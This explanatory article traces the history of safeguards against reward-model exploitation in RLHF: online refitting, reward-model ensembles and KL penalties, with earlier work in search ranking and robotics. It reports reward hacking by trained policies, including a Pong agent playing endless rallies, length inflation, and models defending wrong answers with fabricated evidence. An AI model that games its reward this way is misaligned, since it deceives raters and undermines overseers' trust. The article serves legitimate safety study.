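# Early safeguards against policies that exploit learned reward models

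## Learned reward models and how a policy exploits them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward goals that people can recognize but have trouble writing down. People compare samples of the system's behavior, a second model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and further training adjusts the system to score well on those predictions. The early applications were mostly control problems, and the method became widely known with ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the series of steps that make a raw language model useful, and calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective".

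Because the reward is a proxy, training can produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but people do not want. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation of the reward model. The early safeguards, all in use by 2020, were repeatedly refitting the reward model, combining several reward models, and penalizing the policy for moving far from its starting point.

### Scores from comparisons

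The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a whole response. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the policy's behavior a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to make high-reward behavior more likely. This works when someone can program the reward, as with the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which nobody knows how to program the reward. Having a person score everything the policy does would take too much human time, since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model on them, and use it to score the rest.

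The judgments are usually comparisons: a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. With a score gap of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scored output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The Elo rating system used in chess uses the same formula on a different scale, and a gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

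Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen option 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

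The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on. The true reward is the quality people want, which human choices record imperfectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which language models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or cherry-picked evidence, which raised human approval while correctness hardly changed. In that case, the raters misjudged the answers. Most research on exploitation concerns a different error, the mismatch between the raters' judgments and the reward model that imitates them.

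### How a good predictor becomes a bad target

An invented example shows how that error grows. Suppose a language model answers questions in 50 to 200 words, and within that range people prefer longer answers because they cover more. A reward model could fit these choices by giving 0.01 points per word. Suppose the value people place on an answer also rises by 0.01 points per word up to 200 words, but then falls by 0.01 points for each further word because the padding starts to annoy them. The reward model would still match people's preferences on every labeled pair, because none of those answers is longer than 200 words.

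Further training lengthens the answers to 400 words. The proxy reward rises to 4, but the true reward falls to 0, which is lower than the true reward for the shortest answer the model gave at the start. The reward model predicts that 88% of people would prefer the 400-word answer to a 200-word one, but only 12% would.

The reward model is fitted to the outputs that existed when people did the labeling, and it can only extrapolate to outputs longer than 200 words. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy's outputs, and more and more of them fall where there are no labels. Training favors outputs that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them, so it selects the model's overestimates along with real quality. If the reward model instead undervalued short, witty answers by just as much, the policy would only produce fewer of them, which is a bounded loss.

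Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons does not reveal the problem if those comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data. The rule in the example would get a top score on such a test. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between the reward model's prediction quality on the outputs that supplied the comparisons and its prediction quality on the optimized policy's outputs.

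More labels of the same kind may not help either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze the case in which no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. The best approximation then depends on which outputs it has to cover. In the invented example, the best straight line slopes upward for judgments of 50-to-200-word answers and downward for judgments of 300-to-500-word answers. Unlimited labels from the first range would only make the estimate of the upward line more precise. They conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data and unlimited training. This argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent human preferences. A richer model could represent the turn at 200 words, though it would still need some labels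 from beyond that point to learn where the turn comes.

### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, follows David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant in separating four mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most here.

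Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a simple version in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the proxy's noise have equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points better in true reward. The proxy overstates the gain, but the average true reward never falls as the proxy rises. Such mild noise therefore cannot cause overoptimization, the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward declines.

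*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that is the sum of the goal and an error. It finds that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top-scoring cases, because the highest scores come more from rare, enormous errors than from real quality.

The word-count example is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs out of the range where the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat because Bayesian statistics offers a standard correction for noise. It treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behavior changes abruptly once the system leaves familiar conditions. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

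The other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial. In the causal case, for example, a writer's knowledge might make an answer both longer and better, so lengthening the answer would not improve it. In the adversarial case, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models they were using in 2022 were not capable of this.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

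If exploitation comes from leaving the region where the labels are, it helps to have a number for the distance. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, usually the model from which training started,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over outputs x drawn from π of log( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under the new policy than under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but it is not a distance in the strict sense because swapping them generally gives a different number.

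Ten nats means that the new policy's outputs are typically about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. In a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), that averages 0.1 nats per token, which makes each token only about 10% more likely than before.

For comparison, best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The resulting output distribution diverges from the original model's by log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

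KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward and still have a large divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. Suppose a model apologizes in one response out of 20, and training makes it apologize every time without changing the distribution of its apologetic responses. The divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. If the reward model overvalues apologies, this is enough for the policy to exploit that error completely.

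### Length, apologies and other real cases

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A preference for longer responses is better documented. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between response length and score in a standard Bradley-Terry reward model trained on a public preference dataset. The correlation alone does not prove an error, since longer answers may well be better on average.

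Stronger evidence comes from training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and its average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescaled the reward to discourage needless length raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Its gains were comparable to the standard method's or better, so the extra length had added essentially no benefit.

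Correcting a known bias by hand can create other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects results showing that two methods that weakened the link between reward and length also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer response. The paper argues that suppressing one bias redirects optimization pressure toward others.

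There is a theoretical reason to doubt that careful design can eliminate such openings. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. The result shows that harmful policies exist somewhere in that set, but a given training run may never reach them, and practical safeguards depend on that.

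### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Researchers had described much of this worry before anyone trained a large neural network on a learned model of human preferences. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including avoiding reward hacking. It defined reward hacking as exploiting a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the designer's objective but perverts its intent. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which may close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess, or make messes to clean if rewarded for cleaning up.

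"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" traces reward hacking to six sources. One is Goodhart's law. For example, a designer notices that cleaning goes well when a robot uses a lot of bleach and rewards it for bleach consumption, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. Another source, "abstract rewards", describes a problem that later appeared in reward models. A learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has pathologically high values along even one dimension. The other four are goals the agent can observe only in part, the complexity of the system, feedback loops, and reward signals held in physical hardware that an agent could tamper with.

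*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, distinguished reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward process, from "reward gaming", in which the agent exploits mistakes in an intact reward process. A better reward model would in principle prevent gaming, but whether one can do so in practice is uncertain, and according to the agenda this uncertainty is possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling.

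Amodei and colleagues listed ten remedies and called them preliminary. Several aim at tampering or at software faults: careful engineering, planning ahead with a model of the world, hiding from the agent how its reward arises, making it indifferent to certain variables, and trip wires that expose an attempted hack. They also suggested capping the reward and borrowing defenses against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has built to fool a neural network. The last three bear directly on what came later:

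- Multiple rewards: combine several reward functions by averaging, taking the minimum or taking quantiles. The paper warned that some bad behavior might fool all of them at once.
- Adversarial reward functions: replace the static reward with an agent of its own that looks for cases the system rates highly and a human would rate low.
- Reward pretraining: fit the reward function in advance and then leave it fixed, so that the agent cannot influence it. The paper conceded that this gives up any chance to correct the reward later.

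The third proposal is to protect the reward model by freezing it, which is in tension with refitting it during training. None of the ten proposals penalizes a policy for moving away from a pretrained model. The closest idea is in the chapter on side effects, which considers starting from a known safe policy and improving it. A separate chapter treats distributional shift as a different problem from reward hacking, although later work came to explain much of reward hacking as a result of distributional shift.

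### The three safeguards

Online refitting collects new human judgments on the policy's current behavior during training and retrains the reward model on them, so that labels exist for the region the policy has entered. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models trained separately for the same task, on the expectation that they will not all make the same mistakes. A KL penalty leaves the reward model as it is and trains the policy on

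reward-model score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the weight β sets how much extra score the policy must gain for each nat it moves from the reference model.

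## Preference learning in search ranking and robotics before 2017

Researchers were training systems on human comparisons well before 2017, mainly to improve search results and to teach robots tasks whose reward nobody could program. Some of these systems used methods similar to the three safeguards. Several requested new judgments as the policy changed and measured the uncertainty in what they had learned, and one limited the KL divergence of each policy update. Their designers usually said they did this to use less of a person's time. The clearest concern about an optimizer exploiting errors came from work on search and advertising logs, where the learner could not collect new feedback.

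### Rankings learned from clicks

Clicks are easy to collect as preference data, but they are not absolute judgments of a page's quality. People rarely look far down a list of results, so they click the most promising links among those they see, even if the whole list is poor. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) cites a test of three ranking methods in which the average position of users' clicks was about 6 under each method, although people judged the methods to be substantially different in quality.

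His solution was to extract comparisons. A person who clicks the third link but skips the second has probably seen both and preferred the third. Clicks on links 1, 3 and 7 therefore produce five comparisons: link 3 beats link 2, and link 7 beats links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

Joachims fitted a score to these comparisons. Each link's score was a weighted sum of features he designed by hand, such as its position in other search engines, the length of its address and the overlap between its title and the search words. Training favored small weights and penalized any shortfall when a preferred link did not score at least 1 point above its rival. As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters. The learned weights are easy to inspect. Overlap with the title had the largest weight, 0.60, and a long address lowered the score.

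Joachims's search engine, Striver, gave its optimizer little freedom. It collected the top 100 links from each of five existing engines and sorted them by score, so it could promote a bad page that one of those engines had found, but it could not create a page that would score well. If the candidates were random draws, picking the best of 500 would correspond to a KL divergence of about 5.2 nats from the original distribution.

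After about 20 researchers and students had used Striver for three weeks, Joachims trained the ranking function once and tested it on new searches. He interleaved its results with Google's so that users saw almost equal numbers from each at any depth and could not tell which was which. In 29 of 88 searches, users clicked on more of the learned function's links, and in 13 they clicked on more of Google's. The rest were ties or had no clicks. Because the clicks came from people looking at the optimized ranking, useless links with high scores would have counted against it.

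For every clicked link, Joachims added 50 artificial training comparisons in which it beat a random candidate. These stabilized the result and kept the learned function "somewhat close to the original rankings", much as a penalty for leaving a reference model would. He left repeated rounds of learning and feedback to future work, along with the question of "spamming", in which a user keeps clicking the same links to push them up. Spamming differs from reward model exploitation, which arises in ordinary training without anyone corrupting the data.

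Live comparison later became a learning method. In 2009, Yisong Yue and Joachims introduced the "dueling bandits" problem, in which the learner repeatedly shows users interleaved results from two ranking functions and moves toward the winner. The method uses no reward model, so there are no reward-model errors to exploit, although the ranking can still drift toward links that people click and then regret. Unlike training against a reward model, it needs new user behavior for every improvement.

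### Learning from old logs

Companies hold large logs of past results and users' responses to them, and can save time and money by improving a system from the log alone. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied how to choose a new policy this way. Each log entry records an input x, the old policy's output y, the feedback δ, and the probability p that the old policy would choose y.

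One option is to fit a model that predicts the feedback for every possible output, then train a policy on the predictions. This is the same two-step design as reinforcement learning on a frozen reward model. Swaminathan and Joachims rejected it, citing Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford's 2009 observation that it generalizes poorly.

Some methods reweighted the feedback. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce an output, the feedback on that output counts twice. Outputs that were rare under the old policy can therefore get very large weights. If the old policy showed a page with probability 0.01 and a new policy would show it with probability 0.8, the weight is 80, so one satisfied user counts as 80. An optimizer that searches through many policies will tend to pick one that puts large weights on cases where the feedback happened to be good.

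Swaminathan and Joachims added two protections. They clipped every weight at a maximum M, so that with M = 10 the satisfied user would count only 10 times, and they penalized policies whose reweighted feedback varied widely from entry to entry. With δ as a loss that runs from −1 (best) to 0 (worst), training minimizes

average of δ × min(M, π(y|x) / p) + λ × √(Var / n)

where π is the new policy, Var is the sample variance of the reweighted losses, n is the number of log entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to find the policy with the best guarantee, which may not be the one with the best estimate. A policy similar to the old one has a reliable estimate, while a policy that favors outputs the old one rarely tried does not. A low variance also tightens the guarantee faster as data accumulate: according to *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), the main error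 term then shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The ratio π(y|x)/p also appears, inside a logarithm, in the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. Both penalties discourage large departures from the policy that produced the data. The variance penalty is at most λM/(2√n), so it shrinks toward zero as the log grows, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed β does not depend on how many human judgments were used to train the reward model.

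Swaminathan and Joachims also described a failure that closely resembles exploitation. If losses run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), a policy that never produces any of the logged outputs has an estimated loss of 0, the best possible, with zero variance. The optimizer therefore selects a policy about which the log contains no information. Shifting the losses to run from −1 to 0 removes the problem, because outputs missing from the log then count as the worst possible. Setting λ too high brings the problem back, since a policy that avoids all the logged outputs has no variance to penalize.

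In tests with simulated feedback, the variance penalty produced significantly better policies on all four labeling datasets. With one training algorithm, the penalty reduced the average number of wrong labels from 2.81 to 2.20 on one dataset, but only from 0.921 to 0.918 on another.

This argument for caution follows from having a fixed dataset and an optimizer that can choose among many policies, and does not draw on AI safety. It mainly addresses noise and thin coverage in the data, and offers no protection if users reliably click on sensational headlines and regret it later.

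### Robots that request comparisons

In robotics, a person could judge new behavior but answer only a limited number of questions. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) tested a method in which the robot demonstrates a policy and a person ranks it against earlier ones. The system then refits its estimate of the person's preferences and uses it to build the next policy. They tested the method on a single robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

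*Preference-Based Policy Learning* studied whether robots could learn without a simulator while human labor and computing costs stayed "within reasonable limits". The method refit its estimate of policy quality online, with a new judgment after every new policy. It chose each policy by a weighted sum of the policy's estimated quality and its difference from earlier demonstrations. This pushed policies away from familiar behavior, whereas a KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference policy.

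A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose the next demonstration more systematically. It clustered the robot's sensor and motor readings into a set of states and described a behavior by the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. A linear utility function gave each state a weight, which was 0 for states that had not appeared in any demonstration.

This representation happens to limit exploitation. The fractions add up to 1, so no behavior can score higher than the largest weight. The weights sum to zero because the method learns them from differences between behaviors. So once the system has learned anything, some familiar state has a positive weight and scores higher than every unfamiliar one.

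Akrour and colleagues regarded the zero weights as a drawback, since they gave the robot no reason to discover new states. They therefore considered all the utility functions that agreed with the rankings so far, and looked for the policy with the highest expected value of

max(utility of the new behavior, utility of the best behavior so far)

Suppose two utility functions fit the rankings equally well, and both give the best behavior so far a score of 5. Behavior A scores 6 under both functions, while behavior B scores 9 under one and 1 under the other. A has the higher average, 6 to 5, and the higher minimum, 6 to 1. The APRIL rule scores A at 6 and B at 7, so the robot demonstrates B.

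The rule rewards disagreement between plausible utility functions, whereas taking their minimum, one of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, penalizes it. Optimism makes sense here because a person ranks the next demonstration. If B turns out badly, the robot has used only one ranking and keeps its previous best policy. An optimizer that trains for thousands of steps between judgments lacks this protection.

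Akrour and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, with a program in place of the person. After about 15 rankings, the method matched one that had started with an expert's demonstration. In 2014, *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, kept the loop of paired comparisons and allowed for the person's limited competence by modeling uncertainty about their answers as well as their preferences.

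Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* described a way to learn a policy from an expert's preferences without learning a reward. The system showed the expert two short runs that began in the same situation and asked which was closer to the behavior the expert had in mind. It used the answers to compute a probability distribution over policies that might be the expert's target, then chose the most probable policy in a large sample. A policy in this setup can at best match the target, so there is no score to raise indefinitely.

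Wilson and colleagues wanted to learn the target "with as few queries as possible", so they used uncertainty to choose the questions. Under one rule, they drew two policies from the distribution and requested a comparison where the policies behaved very differently. Under another, they searched for the question whose answer would change the distribution most. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 questions chosen by the second rule worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Careful selection helped only slightly on two of the other three tasks.

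### Ratings for a robot hand

The system closest to the later safeguards taught a five-fingered robot hand to grasp a box. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues had a person rate grasps from −1,000 to 1,000 and fitted a reward model that predicted the rating from the fingertip forces. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction an uncertainty that grows with distance from the rated examples.

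Daniel and colleagues argued that samples from the initial policy were not enough to build a reward model, because the reward learner "would not observe good samples". Early grasps are bad, so ratings of them contain little information about good ones. The policy and the reward model therefore had to develop together. This is an argument for refitting the reward model online, but it is motivated by uninformative early data rather than by concern about exploitation.

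After each round of grasps, the system picked an outcome that had a good chance of beating the best one rated so far. It requested a rating if the reward model's uncertainty about that outcome was large compared with the noise in the person's ratings. The rule was meant to save ratings, but it would also tend to expose exploitation early, because overestimates do the most damage among these promising outcomes. In a simulation, raising the uncertainty threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 times the noise cut the number of requests by about half and moderately reduced performance.

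The policy trained on the reward model's average prediction, so an uncertain high score counted as much as a certain one. The average was still fairly conservative, because this Gaussian process predicts zero, the middle of the rating scale, when an outcome is far from every rated example. In the word-count example, the score from such a model would drift back toward zero instead of continuing to rise up to 400 words.

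Daniel and colleagues also chose a learning algorithm that caps the KL divergence between the policy that has just collected data and the next one. They valued its tendency to "stay close to the data", since the reward model could predict correctly only in regions the robot had already visited. Later KL penalties rest on essentially the same reasoning. But the reference policy here changes with every update, so the cap limits the size of each update without limiting how much the policy could change in total as new ratings arrived.

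One of the three trials became an unplanned test of the system when a thumb joint malfunctioned and the hand could no longer repeat its best grasps. The policy switched to a different strategy, for which the reward model had no ratings. Because uncertainty was now higher, the system requested more ratings (27 in total, compared with 6 and 12 in the other trials), and the robot again learned a successful grasp.

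In a further trial, the robot learned to grasp a pestle reliably using only the ratings from the first trial with the box, so the reward model was effectively frozen. Daniel and colleagues graded the grasps on a separate scale not used in training, which would have revealed a fall in true quality. The results show no overoptimization, but they come from one trial with a reward model that received only fingertip forces as input.

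Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, then tied requests for ratings more closely to the policy. Under their rule, the system requests a rating only if the expected KL divergence between the next policy with that rating and the next policy without it exceeds a threshold. On a simulated arm, the new rule achieved similar reward to the best standard rule they had tried, with fewer ratings.

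### Two explanations for the different aims

By 2015, robotics researchers could already use online refitting, explicit uncertainty and a limit on KL divergence. In 2017, mainly the scale of the problem and the reason for using these tools changed. The earlier researchers said little about exploitation of learned rewards, and there are two plausible explanations for this.

One explanation is that people worried about AI accidents went looking for this kind of failure. Daniel and colleagues wrote that hand-coded rewards often lead to "undesired emergent behavior". In their own comparison, a hand-written reward for total grip force taught the robot to lift the box but not to keep its original orientation. They treated a learned reward as the cure, whereas Amodei and colleagues counted learned rewards among the things a system might hack. But people could notice this kind of failure without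 being concerned about safety. Swaminathan and Joachims had no safety motive, yet they found an optimum in the region without data and explained it clearly.

The second explanation is that the earlier systems left little to exploit. The policies in the APRIL tests had 37 and 397 adjustable weights, those of Wilson and colleagues had between 12 and 100 parameters, and the robot hand had 15 joints and made 150 attempts per trial. Most of the learned scores depended on features that a person had chosen for their relevance to the task. A linear score is not safe in itself, as the word-count example shows, but a policy has few ways to reach a meaningless extreme score when the inputs have narrow limits and the search is short.

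The older experiments offer some support for this view because they measured true performance. Wilson and colleagues plotted the task's real reward, Akrour and colleagues counted the steps the car needed to reach the top, and Joachims tracked which links people clicked. A large, lasting decline would have been hard to miss. However, these researchers did not plot the learned score beside the true one, and the robotics systems kept collecting judgments in almost every experiment. A policy may have started to exploit an error in the learned score, then lost the advantage at the next rating. If so, collecting judgments throughout training, a routine meant to save labor, also served as a safeguard without anyone noticing.

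Rerunning the old systems could show whether frequent judgments hid reward exploitation or whether the optimizers and reward models were too limited to produce it. An experimenter would freeze the reward model, run the original optimizer much longer, and track both learned and true reward. If true reward fell, frequent judgments had been hiding the problem. If it fell only with a stronger optimizer or a reward model with richer inputs, that would support the second explanation.

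Such a test would provide less evidence about motives. To study those, it is more useful to look at researchers who trained strong optimizers on learned rewards for ordinary engineering reasons, as some did in music and dialogue from 2016 on. If they also ran into exploitation and built defenses against it, practical need was enough to produce the safeguards. If they overlooked failures that safety-minded researchers found in similar systems, the first explanation would look stronger.

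## Refitting and averaging reward models in Atari and simulated robotics (2017)

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used much stronger optimizers in the robotics researchers' loop of demonstration and comparison. Their policies and reward models were neural networks, and in the Atari games both worked from screen images instead of hand-chosen features. The system refitted its reward model throughout training and averaged the scores of several reward models. The team also tested the system without each of these parts, and one test produced an early example of a policy exploiting a learned reward.

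### The safety motive

Paul Christiano and colleagues begin with the problem that a robot may optimize a simple hand-written reward without doing what people want. They connect this difficulty to "recent concerns about misalignment" between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Christiano and another member of the team, Dario Amodei, had also co-written "Concrete Problems".

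The announcements were more explicit about safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described removing the need for hand-written goals as a step toward safe AI, and presented the research as typical of the company's safety team. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behavior.

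All of this is a reason to learn a reward from people, but it does not explain why the learned reward would need protection from the policy. The longer version of the paper addresses this in one sentence of its introduction, stating that collecting feedback online improves performance and prevents the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues has a shorter introduction without that sentence. Leike and colleagues added that a person who keeps giving feedback can spot and correct undesired behavior, which they called a crucial part of any safety system.

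Christiano and colleagues give no such justification for the ensemble. They list it among several changes that early experiments had shown to help, and elsewhere describe it as a way to cope with nonlinear reward models and modern deep reinforcement learning. Like their predecessors in robotics, they also wanted to use little human time.

### Three processes running at once

The system ran three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy acted in its environment while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward model's score. The second picked pairs of clips from the policy's behavior and sent them to a person to compare. The third retrained the reward model on the person's answers and passed the updated model back to the policy. The policy could therefore keep training while people compared clips.

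Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They could choose a clip, declare a tie, or answer that they could not tell, in which case the system discarded the pair. The reward model gave a reward to every step of behavior, and a clip's score R was the sum over its steps. Christiano and colleagues then used the Bradley-Terry formula with one change, which was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time:

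P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))) + 0.05

The predicted probability is capped at 95%, so one answer that contradicts the prediction adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. Without the cap, a careless mistake on a pair with a score gap of 10 would add about 10, and training would distort the rewards to fit it.

Labels arrived fastest at the start. In the Atari games, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy, and the reward model trained on these before reinforcement learning began, because a policy that learns from a bad reward model early on may never recover. After T frames, the labeling rate was roughly proportional to

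5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

The labeling rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Over 50 million frames, this schedule puts only about a quarter of the labels collected during training in the second half. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the labeling rate then halved after 2 million steps.

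The falling labeling rate was a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the policy reached new situations. If exploitation mostly develops late, this schedule provides fewer labels when they are most useful. The exact shape of the schedule may not matter much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared falling, constant and rising schedules with the same total number of labels, using simulated judges and a newer algorithm. In most environments, neither the falling nor the rising schedule brought a big gain over the constant one. Labeling continued under all three schedules, so the comparison doesn't show what happens if it stops.

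In the Atari games, the reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues set this limit so that new labels, which came from changed behavior, would still have enough influence once the total grew large. Newer labels gradually replaced those for behavior the policy had abandoned, and by the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 had dropped out.

Because the reward changed during training, the team used trust region policy optimization for the robotics tasks. This method limits the KL divergence of each policy update, much as the 2014 algorithm for the robot hand did. They also increased the incentive for random exploration, because a policy that has settled on one behavior adapts poorly when the reward changes. The system did not penalize the policy's total distance from its starting point. The starting policy acted at random, so there was no reason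 to stay near it.

### The ensemble's two uses

The system normally trained three reward models, each on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons. Each sample was as large as the full dataset but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The system rescaled each model's output separately before averaging the three scores; otherwise, the model with the widest range would have dominated the average.

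The policy trained on this average, which can dilute one model's mistake. Suppose all three models give a familiar, good behavior a score of 4, and give an unfamiliar, worthless behavior scores of 9, 0 and 0. A policy trained on the first model alone would switch to the worthless behavior, but a policy trained on the average would not, because the worthless behavior's average score is only 3. If the first model's score were 15, however, the average would be 5 and the policy would switch.

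Scores of 9, 0 and 0 also have the same average as scores of 3, 3 and 3. The system did not take the minimum score, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested a year earlier, or subtract a penalty for disagreement, as later conservative ensembles do. A policy was therefore not penalized for behavior that the reward models disagreed about, as long as the average score was high.

The system used disagreement among its reward models to choose which clips to show people. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs for which the predictions varied most. A pair was a good candidate if the three models put the chance that a person would prefer clip A at 90%, 50% and 10%, but not if all three put it at 50%, even though the average prediction is the same.

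Choosing clips on which the reward models disagreed could also work against exploitation. According to the conference version, the candidate clips came from the policy's latest behavior. If the policy found a behavior that only one reward model overrated, the models would tend to disagree about it, and a person would probably see it soon. An error shared by all three models would not make the behavior more likely to be shown to a person. Such errors are likely, because the models had the same design and learned from overlapping samples of the same answers.

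### Training without later labels

The main experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a known true reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure results. They also blacked out the score display in the games. With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robotics tasks. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The system did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. The team also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward existed.

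To find out which parts mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. On the robotics tasks, each version had 700 synthetic labels and five runs. On the Atari games, it had 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so no human misjudgments affected the results. Three of the versions bear on refitting and ensembles:

- No online queries: all the labels came from the beginning of training.
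- Random queries: the ensemble stayed, but the system picked pairs at random.
- No ensemble: a single reward model supplied the reward, and the system again picked pairs at random.

The other versions removed some of the regularization, compared single moments instead of clips, or trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues highlighted the poor results of training without online queries. As the policy changed, it encountered situations that differed from those in the labels, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

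An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and hardly ever scores, so the early labels presumably contained much information about losing points and little about winning them. A policy trained on the resulting reward model would learn to return the ball and soon play rallies much longer than any in the labeled clips, so the reward model would have to extrapolate their value. Leike and colleagues explained that such estimates can be too high and draw the policy toward strange behavior. They called the Pong result reward hacking and said the policy had found that hitting the ball back and forth was better than winning or losing a point.

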